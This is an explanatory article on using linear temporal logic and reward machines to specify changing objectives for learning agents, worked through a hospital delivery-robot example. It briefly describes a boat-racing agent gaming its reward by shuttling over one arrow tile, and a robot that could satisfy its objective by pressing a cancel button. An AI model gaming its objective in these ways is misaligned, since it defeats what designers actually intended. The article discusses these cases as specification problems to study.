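# Temporal Logic as a Way to Specify Changing Objectives for AI Agents

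## What does it mean to give an agent an objective in temporal logic?

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for statements about what happens over time, such as that something will happen eventually, that something else never happens, or that one event comes before another. Linear temporal logic (LTL), the most important of these for agents, treats a history as a single sequence of steps and has operators for "at the next step", "eventually", "always" and "until". Computer scientists first used it to state what a correct program does. Researchers in planning and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, later used the same formulas as objectives for agents. One such objective is "Collect the medicine, then bring it to the ward, and never drive onto the wet floor". A person writes the formula once, and every complete run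 of the agent makes it either true or false.

The more common way to give a learning agent an objective is to assign a number, the reward, to what happens at each step and have the agent collect as much reward as it can. In *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) give the example of a warehouse robot that moves boxes. Its designer has to decide when the reward arrives, how large the penalty for a collision should be relative to the reward for a successful move, and how often to give feedback. In their view, a reward function mixes stating the task with guiding the learner towards it. Their formula for the robot, "Eventually g ∧ Always ¬o", only states the task. Here g stands for the target location, o for an obstacle, ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not".

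### From program verification to agents

LTL goes back to Pnueli's *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977). Most earlier work on program correctness dealt with programs that take an input, compute and stop, so correctness was a relation between input and output. But an operating system is meant to run indefinitely, so its correctness can't be defined that way. Pnueli reduced correctness for both kinds of program to two notions. Invariance means that a property holds throughout the run, for instance that two processes are never in their critical sections at once. Eventuality means that whenever one situation arises, another eventually follows, for instance that the system grants every request. With G for "always" and F for "eventually", he could write eventuality as G(p → F q). He used only these two temporal operators, which he adapted from a tense logic studied by Rescher and Urquhart. Today's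 LTL also has X ("next") and U ("until"). Pnueli remarked that his framework covered anything that evolves in discrete steps, including programs that drive robots, but he took all his examples from computing.

Planning researchers used LTL to express goals that concern the whole course of a plan, not only its final state. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), list such goals alongside constraints on plans and preferences between plans. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, credit Bacchus and co-workers with using the logic in 1996 to describe rewards that depend on the order of events. They went further and proposed replacing the reward function with a variant of LTL, arguing that a task description should not have to change with the environment. Other groups had been training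 agents directly on LTL formulas since about 2014. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, justifies this approach by arguing that people often want something qualitative from an agent, which is hard to turn into numbers without error. The formalism has barely changed. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that have to generalise across formulas, still defines F and G in the standard way and cites the 1977 paper for the logic.

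### The environment, the policy and the return

Both kinds of objective require a model of the agent's world, and the standard one is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state (or a distribution over starting states), and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

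Consider, as an example, a delivery robot that starts in cell 3 of a six-cell hospital corridor. The pharmacy is at one end, the ward is near the other, and the floor just beyond the ward is wet.

| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is there | wet floor | ward | | start | | pharmacy |
| Label | {w} | {d} | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | {m} |

The states are the cells. The actions are left and right, and a move into the wall at either end leaves the robot where it is. For now, every move succeeds.

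A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each situation. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state, so a robot following one does the same thing (or chooses among actions with the same probabilities) every time it is in cell 3. A policy with memory can also depend on the history, so the robot can go right from cell 3 on its first visit and left on its second.

A Markovian reward is a number that depends only on the latest transition: the state, the action and the state that follows. Write r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on for the rewards along a run. The discounted return of the run is

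r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σₜ γᵗrₜ,

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Since chance may play a part in the run, the usual objective is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

### Propositions, labels and traces

A formula is built from propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each step. The robot example uses three: m, "the robot is at the pharmacy"; d, "the robot is at the ward"; and w, "the robot is on the wet floor". A labelling function L maps each state of the environment to the set of propositions true in it, as the bottom row of the table shows. For example, L(5) = {m}, and L(3) is the empty set ∅.

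As the robot moves, the labels of the cells it passes through form a trace. The shortest successful run visits cells 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, and its trace is ∅, ∅, {m}, ∅, ∅, ∅, {d}. Cells 2, 3 and 4 all appear as ∅. Because the trace leaves out which cell the robot is in, a hospital with another floor plan can use the same formula with a new labelling function. But judging a run by its trace depends heavily on the labels being correct. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, describe the labelling function as a classifier, and a classifier can be wrong. For example, a robot with a broken moisture sensor can sit in a puddle and produce a trace in which w never occurs.

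### The operators

The grammar of LTL fits on one line:

φ ::= a | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | F φ | G φ | φ U φ

Any proposition a is a formula, and applying "not", "and", "or" or a temporal operator to formulas gives another formula. The implication p → q is shorthand for ¬p ∨ q. Standard LTL evaluates formulas on infinite traces, starting at step 0. Below, the dots stand for ∅ at every later step.

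| Formula | True of a trace when | Satisfied by | Violated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| X m | m is true at step 1 | ∅, {m}, ∅, … | {m}, ∅, ∅, … |
| F d | d is true at some step i ≥ 0 | ∅, ∅, {d}, ∅, … | ∅, ∅, ∅, … |
| G ¬w | w is false at every step i ≥ 0 | {m}, ∅, {d}, ∅, … | ∅, ∅, {w}, ∅, … |
| ¬w U d | d is true at some step i ≥ 0, and w is false at every step before i | ∅, {d}, {w}, ∅, … | ∅, {w}, {d}, ∅, … |

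When a whole formula φ replaces the proposition, "φ is true at step i" means that the part of the trace from step i onwards satisfies φ, so operators can be nested. The present counts as part of the future, as it did for Pnueli, so a robot already at the ward satisfies F d. φ U ψ is false unless ψ comes true at some point. After that point φ may be false, so the wet floor in the last row doesn't violate the formula once the robot has been to the ward. Alechina and Logan note in their lecture slides, *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and Temporal Logic*, that F and G can be defined from the other operators: F φ is "true U φ", and G φ is ¬F¬φ.

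Alechina and Logan's slides also include an example of nested operators. In a small boat-racing game, the agent earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the arrow's direction, and it learns to shuttle back and forth over one tile without completing the course. The slides describe the intended lap with four conditions, one per arrow. The first, G(up → X(¬up U right)), means that whenever the boat is on the "up" arrow, from the next step on it stays off that arrow until it reaches the "right" one. The other three follow the same pattern for the rest of the course. Together the conditions rule out the shuttling, but they don't require the boat to start. If it never touches an arrow, the left-hand side of every implication is false at every step, so all four conditions are true. A designer who wants laps has to add something like F up.

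### A formula for the delivery robot

The robot's objective is

F(m ∧ F d) ∧ G¬w.

The first half is true if the robot is at the pharmacy at some step and reaches the ward from there. The second half is true if the robot never enters the wet floor. On the shortest successful run, m is true at step 2 and d at step 6, so F d is true at step 2 and F(m ∧ F d) is true at step 0. If the robot then moves back and forth between cells 2 and 1 forever, w is never true and the trace satisfies the whole formula.

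The nesting enforces the order of the visits. Suppose the robot goes to the ward first, then to the pharmacy, and stays there. Its trace satisfies F m ∧ F d because both visits happen. It does not satisfy F(m ∧ F d) because the robot never visits the ward at or after a visit to the pharmacy. Longer errands follow the same pattern. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) tests agents on formulas they have not met in training, including chains of the form F(α₁ ∧ (F α₂ ∧ …)), with each target inside the scope of the one before.

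This formula allows the robot to visit the ward on its way to the pharmacy, and to take a year to complete the trip. Nothing in the formula represents the medicine either, because m is true whenever the robot is at the pharmacy, whether or not anyone has put a package on it. A designer who cares about the package needs to add a proposition for it.

### "Never" and "eventually"

Short formulas can express different objectives, as in these three standard control engineering exercises, taken from Yang and colleagues. In Cart-Pole, a cart moves back and forth to balance a pole, and the objective is G up. In Mountain-Car, a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley, and the objective is F goal. In Pendulum-Swing-Up, the controller swings a hanging pendulum to the top and holds it there. The objective is F G up, meaning that from some step on, the pendulum is up at every step.

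G up is a safety formula, which means that any violation can be detected after finitely many steps. Once the pole falls, nothing that happens later can satisfy the formula. No finite number of steps can confirm success, because a pole that has stood for a million steps may fall at the next one. F goal is satisfied as soon as the car arrives, but no finite stretch of failure proves that the car will never arrive. Yang and colleagues follow the classification of Manna and Pnueli (1987) in calling such formulas guarantee formulas. F G up belongs to neither class, because a pendulum that has fallen may still come to rest at the top and one that is at the top may still fall, so no finite observation can show whether the formula is satisfied or violated.

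A few formulas belong to both classes. The first two steps determine whether a ∧ X a is true, whatever comes later, and Yang and colleagues call such formulas finitary. They are the easy cases for a learner, but they get long in plain LTL, where "a holds for 100 steps" is a conjunction of a hundred terms.

The delivery formula combines a guarantee part, F(m ∧ F d), with a safety part, G¬w. A run can therefore fail in two ways. The robot can enter cell 0, where the floor is wet, which is detectable as soon as it happens. It can also never complete the delivery, which no finite part of the run can confirm. Even after completing the delivery without entering the wet cell, the robot has not yet satisfied the formula, because it could still enter that cell later in the trace.

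### Traces that end

That last consequence is awkward for a robot whose shift ends, or for a learner that trains in episodes. The usual remedy is LTLf, which keeps the grammar of LTL but evaluates formulas on finite traces. In LTLf, F φ means that φ comes true by the last step, and G φ means that φ holds at every step up to and including the last. The delivery formula is true on the seven-step trace ∅, ∅, {m}, ∅, ∅, ∅, {d}. Alechina and Logan consider finite traces arguably a better match for the episodes of reinforcement learning.

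The change to finite traces has side effects, which De Giacomo and Vardi describe. X φ is true at a step only if there is a next step and φ is true there, so every formula that begins with X, including X ¬w, is false at the last step. G X ¬w is therefore false on every finite trace, although on infinite traces it is a sensible way to forbid the wet floor from step 1 on. On infinite traces, G F d means that the robot keeps returning to the ward forever, and F G d means that it eventually stays there. On a finite trace, both mean only that d is true at the last step. In LTLf, F G up is true even if the pendulum is only passing through the top when the episode ends, so it does not express the objective of holding the pendulum there.

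De Giacomo and Vardi point out that the problem arises only with direct nesting. A conditional such as G(p → F q), Pnueli's request and response, is still useful because it means that q has come true at or after every occurrence of p by the end of the trace. Still, a formula copied from a textbook on infinite traces needs checking before anyone uses it on episodes.

### Maximising a probability in place of a sum

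A formula sorts runs into those that satisfy it and those that do not. To turn that into an objective for an agent in an uncertain world, one takes the probability that a run under a given policy satisfies the formula. For a policy π this satisfaction probability is

P_π( L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂), … ⊨ φ ),

where s₀, s₁, s₂ are the states of the run and ⊨ means "satisfies". The agent's task is to find the policy that makes it as large as possible. Formally this has the same shape as maximising expected return, as Yang and colleagues show: each run gets a score, and the agent maximises the average. The difference lies in the score, which is 1 or 0 for the run as a whole where the return is a sum of payments made step by step.

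Suppose that moves in the corridor can go wrong, so that a move left from cell 2 ends at the ward with probability 0.9 and carries the robot past it into cell 0 with probability 0.1. A robot that fetches the medicine, delivers it once and then stays in cells 2 to 5 satisfies the formula with probability 0.9. No policy can do better, since every delivery involves at least one such move. A robot that keeps making deliveries forever has a satisfaction probability of zero, because it completes n deliveries without a slip with probability 0.9ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. To act optimally, the robot has to track how much of the formula its run has already satisfied. An automaton, a simple machine that reads the trace, can keep this record.

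Suppose the robot in the same corridor instead has a plain Markovian reward of 1 for each arrival at the ward and a penalty of 1 for each arrival on the wet floor. Every attempt from cell 2 gains at least 0.8 on average, so the robot maximizes its reward by trying repeatedly, and it has no reason to visit the pharmacy. If the penalty is 20, an attempt loses more than it gains on average, so the robot stays away from the ward. Neither penalty makes the robot deliver once and then keep clear. A different reward could do better, but the designer would have to find it, and it would need, among other things, a memory of what the robot has already done. Jothimurugan and colleagues make that point about the simple task of going to a place and coming back, where a reward attached to states and actions can't depend on which leg of the trip the agent is on.

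Even where memory plays no role, the two criteria can pick different policies. Jothimurugan and colleagues give an example with four states. From the start, the first action leads to the goal or to a dead end, each with probability ½. The second leads to a waiting state, which the agent leaves for the goal with a small probability ε at each step. Under the formula "eventually reach the goal", the first action scores 0.5 and the second scores 1, because an agent that waits is certain to reach the goal eventually. If the agent instead receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends at the goal, with discount factor γ, the expected return is γ/(2(1−γ)) for the first action and εγ²/((1−γ)(1−γ+γε)) for the second. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the returns are 4.5 and about 0.74, so an agent that maximises return chooses the first action and ends up in the dead end half the time. For this γ, waiting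 has the higher return only when ε is above 1/9.

But the formula doesn't account for how long the agent waits. If ε is one in a million, waiting still has a satisfaction probability of 1, even though it takes a million steps on average. For a patient who needs the medicine this afternoon, the discounted return is crude but closer to what matters. Plain LTL has no better way to set a deadline than to count steps with X, and extensions such as signal temporal logic exist partly to fill that gap.

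## How can one fixed formula describe an objective that changes over time?

The delivery formula F(m ∧ F d) ∧ G¬w stays the same throughout the run, but the robot's correct next move depends on what it has already done. When the robot starts in cell 3, it should go right, towards the pharmacy. When it passes through cell 3 again at step 4, it should go left, towards the ward, because it has now been to the pharmacy, and that changes which continuations of its run make the formula true.

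A reward for location can't follow this change. Compare two runs that both end at the ward:

- cells 3, 2, 1, with the trace ∅, ∅, {d}
- cells 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, with the trace ∅, ∅, {m}, ∅, ∅, ∅, {d}

Only the second robot has been to the pharmacy, so only the second should get a reward on arrival. But both runs end with the same transition, a move left from cell 2 into cell 1. A Markovian reward depends only on that transition, so both robots get the same reward.

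Rewards elsewhere in the corridor don't fix this. Every finite Markov decision process with a discounted Markovian reward has an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state. No such policy makes a delivery, because a robot that always goes left from cell 3 never reaches the pharmacy, and one that always goes right from there never reaches the ward. So whatever rewards the designer assigns to the moves, some policy that never delivers earns at least as much as every policy that does.

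### Rewards that depend on the history

A reward is non-Markovian if it depends on more of the run than the latest transition. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove worked out how to plan with such rewards. One of their examples is a robot that earns a reward for delivering coffee only if someone asked for it earlier, perhaps within the last k steps.

Formally, the reward function R assigns a number to every finite history s₀, …, sₙ. There are infinitely many histories, so nobody can write R out as a table. Bacchus and colleagues instead attach a number rᵢ to each of a few formulas φᵢ, and define

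R(s₀, …, sₙ) = the sum of all rᵢ for which the history s₀, …, sₙ satisfies φᵢ.

They use formulas about the past because they think an agent should earn rewards for what has actually happened. This past-time logic replaces F, X and U with "once" (O), "at the previous step" (Y) and "since" (S). The formula d ∧ O m is true when the robot is at the ward and has been to the pharmacy at some point, so it separates the two runs above. But if a robot fetches the medicine once and then shuttles between cells 2 and 1, this formula rewards it on every return to the ward. A designer who wants to reward the robot only once per collection can use d ∧ Y(¬d S m), which is true only on the robot's first step at the ward since its last visit to the pharmacy.

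Even a simple goal is ambiguous. Bacchus and colleagues give different formulas for rewarding the agent at every step it spends at the goal, only on its first arrival, at every step from its first arrival onwards, or at most once every k steps. The first formula encourages the agent to stay at the goal, which may not be what the designer intended.

Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2006), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, built a planner for such problems. They imagine a health-care robot that earns rewards for making sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours, for repeatedly visiting all the rooms of a ward in a given order, and for answering each patient's request in time. They switched to formulas about the future, with an extra symbol $ for "the reward arrives now". If d means "the robot is at the ward", then ¬d U (d ∧ $) rewards only the first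 visit to the ward. Here U is a weak "until", which doesn't require the visit to happen. Formulas about the future suit planners that search forwards from the starting state, because these planners can update them one state at a time. But they also allow nonsense such as X d → $, which rewards the robot now for being at the ward at the next step. Thiébaux and colleagues exclude formulas of that sort.

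### Rewriting the formula during the run

The technique for updating a future-time formula is called progression. If σ is the set of propositions true at the current step, prog(σ, φ) is the formula that the run must satisfy from the next step on for φ to be true now. The rules below for "not", "and", "next" and "until" follow *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021), which uses them to train agents. The rules for F and G can be derived from those for "until" and "not".

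| Formula | Its progression through σ |
|---|---|
| a proposition p | true if p is in σ, otherwise false |
| ¬φ | ¬prog(σ, φ) |
| φ ∧ ψ | prog(σ, φ) ∧ prog(σ, ψ) |
| X φ | φ |
| φ U ψ | prog(σ, ψ) ∨ (prog(σ, φ) ∧ φ U ψ) |
| F φ | prog(σ, φ) ∨ F φ |
| G φ | prog(σ, φ) ∧ G φ |

The rule for each temporal operator splits a formula into a condition on the present and a condition on the future. F φ is true if φ is true now or F φ is true at the next step. G φ is true if φ is true now and G φ is true at the next step.

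Take the delivery formula on the shortest successful run. At steps 0 and 1 the label is ∅. Since m is false, m ∧ F d progresses to false, and F(m ∧ F d) remains. Since w is false too, G¬w also remains, and the whole formula is unchanged. At step 2 the robot reaches the pharmacy and the label is {m}. Now m progresses to true and F d progresses to F d, so

prog({m}, F(m ∧ F d)) = F d ∨ F(m ∧ F d).

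The second half is redundant because any run that satisfies F(m ∧ F d) also satisfies F d. The whole formula therefore reduces to F d ∧ G¬w.

| Step | Cell | Label | What the rest of the run has to satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | ∅ | F(m ∧ F d) ∧ G¬w |
| 1 | 4 | ∅ | F(m ∧ F d) ∧ G¬w |
| 2 | 5 | {m} | F d ∧ G¬w |
| 3–5 | 4, 3, 2 | ∅ | F d ∧ G¬w |
| 6 | 1 | {d} | G¬w |

The robot that goes straight to the ward also ends in cell 1, but its remaining formula is still F(m ∧ F d) ∧ G¬w because it hasn't been to the pharmacy. So the remaining formula shows what the robot still has to do, which its location alone doesn't. If either robot enters cell 0, G¬w progresses to false.

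For a planner, this means that the set of states worth reaching changes during the run. Some planners guide their search with knowledge tied to a fixed set of goal states. Kabanza and Thiébaux (2005) explain in *Search control in planning for temporally extended goals* that these techniques fail for temporal objectives because "the notion of goal state becomes dynamic".

The agent still has to consider the later parts of the formula while it works on the current one. Vaezipoor and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world that has two rooms. Each room has a blue square, but one also has a red square and the other a green one, and the doors lock behind the agent. The task is either "blue, then red" or "blue, then green", with equal probability. An agent given only its next target, blue, can't tell which room to enter and succeeds half the time, while one given the whole remaining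 formula can choose the right room every time.

Vaezipoor and colleagues also prove that their agent needs no memory beyond the remaining formula. The agent receives a reward of 1 when the formula progresses to true and −1 when it progresses to false. With this reward, the best policy that depends only on the current state and the remaining formula earns the same expected discounted return as the best policy that can use the entire history.

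However, when their reward is applied directly to the delivery formula, the robot can earn −1 or 0 but never 1, because G¬w remains after a successful delivery and never progresses to true. The robot does as well by staying in the dry cells and delivering nothing as it does by making the delivery. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019) avoids this by also rewarding the agent when only the safety part of the formula remains. Under this rule, the robot earns its reward when it reaches the ward at step 6. The task ends there, so wet floors after the delivery no longer count.

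### Sequences, triggers, recurrence and persistence

The delivery formula changes what the robot has to do by putting tasks in sequence. F(m ∧ F d) allows an early visit to the ward, which a designer can forbid by writing F d ∧ (¬d U m) instead. Shah and colleagues use this pattern in an example where one event must precede another. If the robot reaches the ward first, ¬d U m progresses to false. It progresses to true if the robot reaches the pharmacy first, and F d remains, as with the nested formula.

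A change can also wait for an event outside the agent's control. Add two propositions to the corridor, alarm for "the fire alarm is ringing" and exit for "the robot is at the emergency exit", and consider

G(alarm → F exit).

As long as the alarm is silent, progression returns the same formula, G(alarm → F exit), and the robot has nothing to do. If the alarm rings when the robot is not at the exit, the formula becomes F exit ∧ G(alarm → F exit), so the robot has to go there. Once it arrives, progression drops F exit and keeps G(alarm → F exit) for the next alarm.

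Adding the alarm formula to the delivery formula gives the robot a new task without suspending the old one, so a robot that finishes its delivery before heading for the exit satisfies both. If the alarm should take priority, the designer must specify this, for example with G(alarm → X(¬d U exit)), which forbids visits to the ward between the alarm and the exit. The X delays the restriction by one step because the robot may be at the ward when the alarm starts. Bacchus and colleagues discuss this kind of objective when they write about requests and commands, which arrive at unpredictable times and which an agent can fulfil, forget or leave to expire. Deadlines on the response need additional formal tools, which a later section covers.

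For a patrol between two places a and b, the formula is

GF a ∧ GF b.

The objective GF a ∧ GF b requires the robot to keep returning to both a and b, but it doesn't have to alternate and may visit location a 100 times between two visits to b. Progression is much less informative here because the remaining formula is always equivalent to the original. GF a progresses to GF a if the robot is at a, and to F a ∧ GF a if it is not, and these two formulas are logically equivalent. The remaining formula therefore doesn't show that the robot has just been to a and should now go to b, and it never becomes true. *LTL2Action* gives a reward for success only when a formula becomes true, and *Jaxolotl* (2026), a benchmark suite for agents trained on many LTL tasks, accordingly lists never-ending tasks as ones that this method doesn't support. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement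 Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) makes the same distinction and notes that rewards for general LTL require tracking additional information.

The last kind of change happens once, at a time the agent chooses. Let home be true in cell 3, and suppose that for this task the robot can also wait where it is. Then

FG home

means that the robot eventually settles at home for good, like the pendulum at the top. As with the patrol, progression always returns something equivalent to the original formula. A designer can combine FG home with the delivery formula to get a robot that delivers the medicine and eventually retires to cell 3, but the formula sets no date for its retirement.

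### Changes from outside the formula

In all these cases, the designer foresaw the change and wrote it into the formula. But a nurse who cancels the delivery and sends the robot to collect laundry replaces one formula with another. Progression doesn't turn the delivery formula into the laundry formula, whatever the robot observes. Vaezipoor and colleagues use both operations in training, drawing a new formula at the start of each episode and progressing it within the episode.

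A designer can anticipate some replacements and write them into the formula. With a proposition cancel, either a delivery or a cancellation satisfies the objective F(m ∧ F d) ∨ F cancel. The risk is that a robot that can reach the cancel button can also satisfy the objective by pressing it.

People's preferences can also change for reasons that no proposition records. Suppose a patient who used to want the medicine brought to the bedside now prefers that the robot stay out of the ward. A formula's truth depends only on the trace, so two runs with the same trace get the same verdict, even if the patient's wishes changed in only one of them. The formula can respond to the change only if the labelling function marks it with a proposition such as "the patient has asked not to be disturbed".

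Uncertainty about the objective can also look like change. Shah and colleagues consider a robot that learns from demonstrations and can't tell whether the order in which its teacher did things was a rule or a coincidence. In one example, the robot gives probability 0.3 to a formula that requires W₁ before W₂ and probability 0.7 to an otherwise identical formula without the ordering. One of their criteria scores a run by adding the probability of each formula it satisfies and subtracting the probability of each formula it violates. Respecting the order satisfies both formulas and scores 1, while ignoring it scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. So the robot should respect the order even though it considers the rule unlikely. Neither formula changes during the run. Once W₁ has happened, both formulas require the same things from then on, so the robot's uncertainty no longer affects what it should do.

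### Why not add the medicine to the state?

An engineer might object that the corridor example proves very little. If the robot has a tray with a sensor, the state can consist of the robot's cell and whether the tray is loaded. A reward of 1 for entering the ward with a loaded tray is then an ordinary Markovian reward, and the policy "right when empty, left when loaded" makes the delivery without memory. If the robot should deliver only once, another bit can record that it has done so.

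Bacchus and colleagues acknowledge at the outset that an ordinary Markov decision process can encode their rewards if its states contain enough history. Thiébaux and colleagues note that rewarding only the first achievement of a goal requires adding one bit to the state. Progression also enlarges the state, by pairing the robot's cell with the remaining formula.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) proves more generally that for some combinations of task and environment, no Markovian reward expresses the task. But *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) stresses that these limits, too, apply to rewards defined on the environment's given states, and refers to a simple construction of new states that removes a counterexample.

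Both a formula and a fixed reward can handle history, but one difference is who builds the memory. A sensor can detect a loaded tray, but many objectives depend on facts that leave no physical trace, such as which end of the corridor the robot visited last or whether a patient's request is still open. With a fixed reward, someone has to decide which of these facts to record and how to update them. Bacchus and colleagues warn that doing this well by hand takes considerable cleverness, especially if the number of states has to stay small.

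Their algorithm starts from the reward formulas, works out what must have been true at earlier steps, and automatically labels each state with just enough history to determine the rewards. They prove that an optimal policy for the enlarged process gives an optimal policy for the original problem. In the worst case, the number of labels is exponential in the length of the formulas, and sometimes no method can avoid this. For example, if a reward depends on whether p was true exactly ten steps ago, the agent has to remember p over the last ten steps, which can take up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different labels. Thiébaux and colleagues reduce the number of labels in practice by creating them only for the states that the planner visits. Today's methods usually build an automaton, as the next section explains. *PlatoLTL* (2026) states explicitly that each progressed formula corresponds to an automaton state.

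The formula is also easier for people to read. A nurse who has learned four operators can check F(m ∧ F d) ∧ G¬w against what she asked for. With the hand-built version, she would have to study the reward, the extra bits and the code that sets and clears them, and then work out what objective they define together. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Do It for HER* that logical specifications bring reward design closer to human language and make rewards easier to interpret.

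But they add that this advantage shrinks when the labelling function is a black box. For example, a nurse who reads the delivery formula can't see that m also covers visits to the pharmacy where the tray stays empty. Olivieri and colleagues propose writing such conditions into the formula itself. In their warehouse example, one proposition becomes a condition on an object's identity number, its weight and its distance from the robot. Doing the same in the delivery formula would make it longer and harder for the nurse to follow, but would let her see what counts as collecting the medicine.

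## How is a formula turned into something an agent can plan or learn with?

In the corridor, progression can turn the delivery formula into only three others: F d ∧ G¬w, G¬w and false. A designer can therefore list all four formulas in advance and write down how each label changes one into another, instead of rewriting the formula at every step. The result is an automaton, and most methods for planning and learning with temporal objectives start by building one.

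### The automaton

A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state, and a transition function δ that gives the next state for each state and label. Some of the states are accepting. The automaton accepts a finite trace if following its labels in order leads from the starting state to an accepting one.

Suppose the robot's episode ends as soon as it delivers the medicine or drives onto the wet floor. (Objectives that never end need a different kind of automaton, which the next section covers.) The automaton for the delivery is then:

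| State | Remaining formula | Next on ∅ | Next on {m} | Next on {d} | Next on {w} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| need medicine | F(m ∧ F d) ∧ G¬w | need medicine | need delivery | need medicine | violated |
| need delivery | F d ∧ G¬w | need delivery | need delivery | done | violated |
| done | G¬w | episode over | | | |
| violated | false | episode over | | | |

The episode ends at "done", the only accepting state, so the automaton strictly speaking represents ¬w U (m ∧ (¬w U d)), which requires the robot to stay off the wet floor until it has been to the pharmacy and then the ward. This is a guarantee formula, which much of the learning literature calls co-safe. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Formulas and Reward Machines* (2021) tracks progress in a similar way, labeling each state with the part of the formula that the agent has yet to satisfy and the end states with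 "true" or "false".

### The product with the corridor

To choose an action, the robot needs its cell as well as the automaton state, so the next step is to pair them. In the product, a state is a pair ⟨s, q⟩ of a cell and an automaton state. The actions are still left and right, and the transition probabilities are

P(⟨s′, q′⟩ | ⟨s, q⟩, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The robot moves as before, and the label of the new cell determines the new automaton state. Six cells and four automaton states make 24 pairs, but the robot can reach only ten of them. For example, it can never be in cell 5 and still need medicine, because arriving there changes the automaton state.

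In the product, arriving at the ward with the medicine is the transition from ⟨2, need delivery⟩ to ⟨1, done⟩, and arriving without it is a different transition, from ⟨2, need medicine⟩ to ⟨1, need medicine⟩. The designer can put a reward of 1 on the transition that completes the delivery and 0 on all the others, and this reward is Markovian.

With a discount factor of 0.9 and moves that always succeed, the best policy has these values. The arrows show its actions.

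| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| need medicine | 0.48 → | 0.53 → | 0.59 → | 0.66 → | |
| need delivery | | 1.00 ← | 0.90 ← | 0.81 ← | 0.73 ← |

From the start in cell 3, the delivery takes six moves. The reward comes with the sixth, so the value is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. In cell 4 before collection, five moves remain and the value is 0.9⁴ = 0.66. In the same cell after collection, three moves remain and the value is 0.9² = 0.81. The best action in cell 4 is to go right before collection and left afterwards. A memoryless policy on the product can do this because the automaton state serves as the memory.

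### Planning with a model and learning without one

If the transition probabilities are known, the robot can compute these values by value iteration. It starts with a value of 0 for every pair and repeatedly applies

V(s, q) ← maxₐ Σ P(⟨s′, q′⟩ | ⟨s, q⟩, a) · [r + γV(s′, q′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next pairs. The first sweep over all the pairs changes only ⟨2, need delivery⟩, whose value becomes 1. The second gives ⟨3, need delivery⟩ the value 0.9, and each further sweep carries the reward one move further back. The start gets its 0.59 in the sixth sweep, and after the eighth nothing changes any more.

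These values are discounted, so they differ from satisfaction probabilities. If a move left from cell 2 slips onto the wet floor with probability 0.1, the best satisfaction probability is 0.9, but the value at the start is 0.9 × 0.59 = 0.53. Setting γ to 1 makes the two equal, but it also gives both actions in cell 4 the same value, because a robot that goes the wrong way can always turn round. The robot can then no longer use the values to choose between them. With γ below 1, the robot favours finishing sooner, but it may also prefer a fast, risky option to a slow, certain one, as the example of the waiting state showed. *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) avoids this conflict by assuming that each action has only one possible outcome in a given state. The policy with the highest discounted reward then also has the highest satisfaction probability.

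A robot that doesn't know the transition probabilities can learn from experience instead, for example by Q-learning. It keeps an estimate Q(s, q, a) of the return from taking action a in the pair ⟨s, q⟩ and acting optimally from then on. After each move it adjusts the estimate towards what it has just observed:

Q(s, q, a) ← Q(s, q, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, q′, a′) − Q(s, q, a)].

The learning rate α controls the size of the adjustment. The robot observes its new cell, looks up the label and advances the automaton by one transition, so it needs only the pairs it visits and doesn't have to build the product beforehand.

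With α = 0.5 and all estimates at 0, the first delivery raises the estimate for going left from ⟨2, need delivery⟩ to 0.5 and leaves all other estimates at 0. If the robot then takes the shortest route every time, the estimate for its first move stays at 0 until the sixth delivery. Q-learning with a table of estimates is guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy if the robot keeps trying every action in every pair and reduces α suitably, but only in the limit.

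### Reward machines

Q-learning on the product treats the reward function as a black box, so the robot learns that a delivery earns a reward of 1 only by making one. But someone had to program that function, and *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) proposes giving the learner access to the program. The program is written as a reward machine, an automaton that outputs rewards as it changes state.

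A simple reward machine has a finite set of states U with a starting state u₀, a function δᵤ(u, σ) that gives the next state when the label is σ, and a function δᵣ(u, σ) that gives a number as the reward. The delivery automaton becomes a reward machine when the designer assigns a reward of 1 to the transition from "need delivery" to "done" and 0 to the rest. In the general version, each machine state has its own reward function, so the reward can also depend on the environment's state and the action, for example to penalize a robot for the force it applies to its joints.

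A reward machine with a single state can express any Markovian reward. With more states, it can reward the same transition differently after different histories, as long as finitely many regular expressions can distinguish those histories. It can't keep an unbounded count, so no reward machine can reward the robot only when it has made exactly as many trips to the pharmacy as to the ward, for runs of any length.

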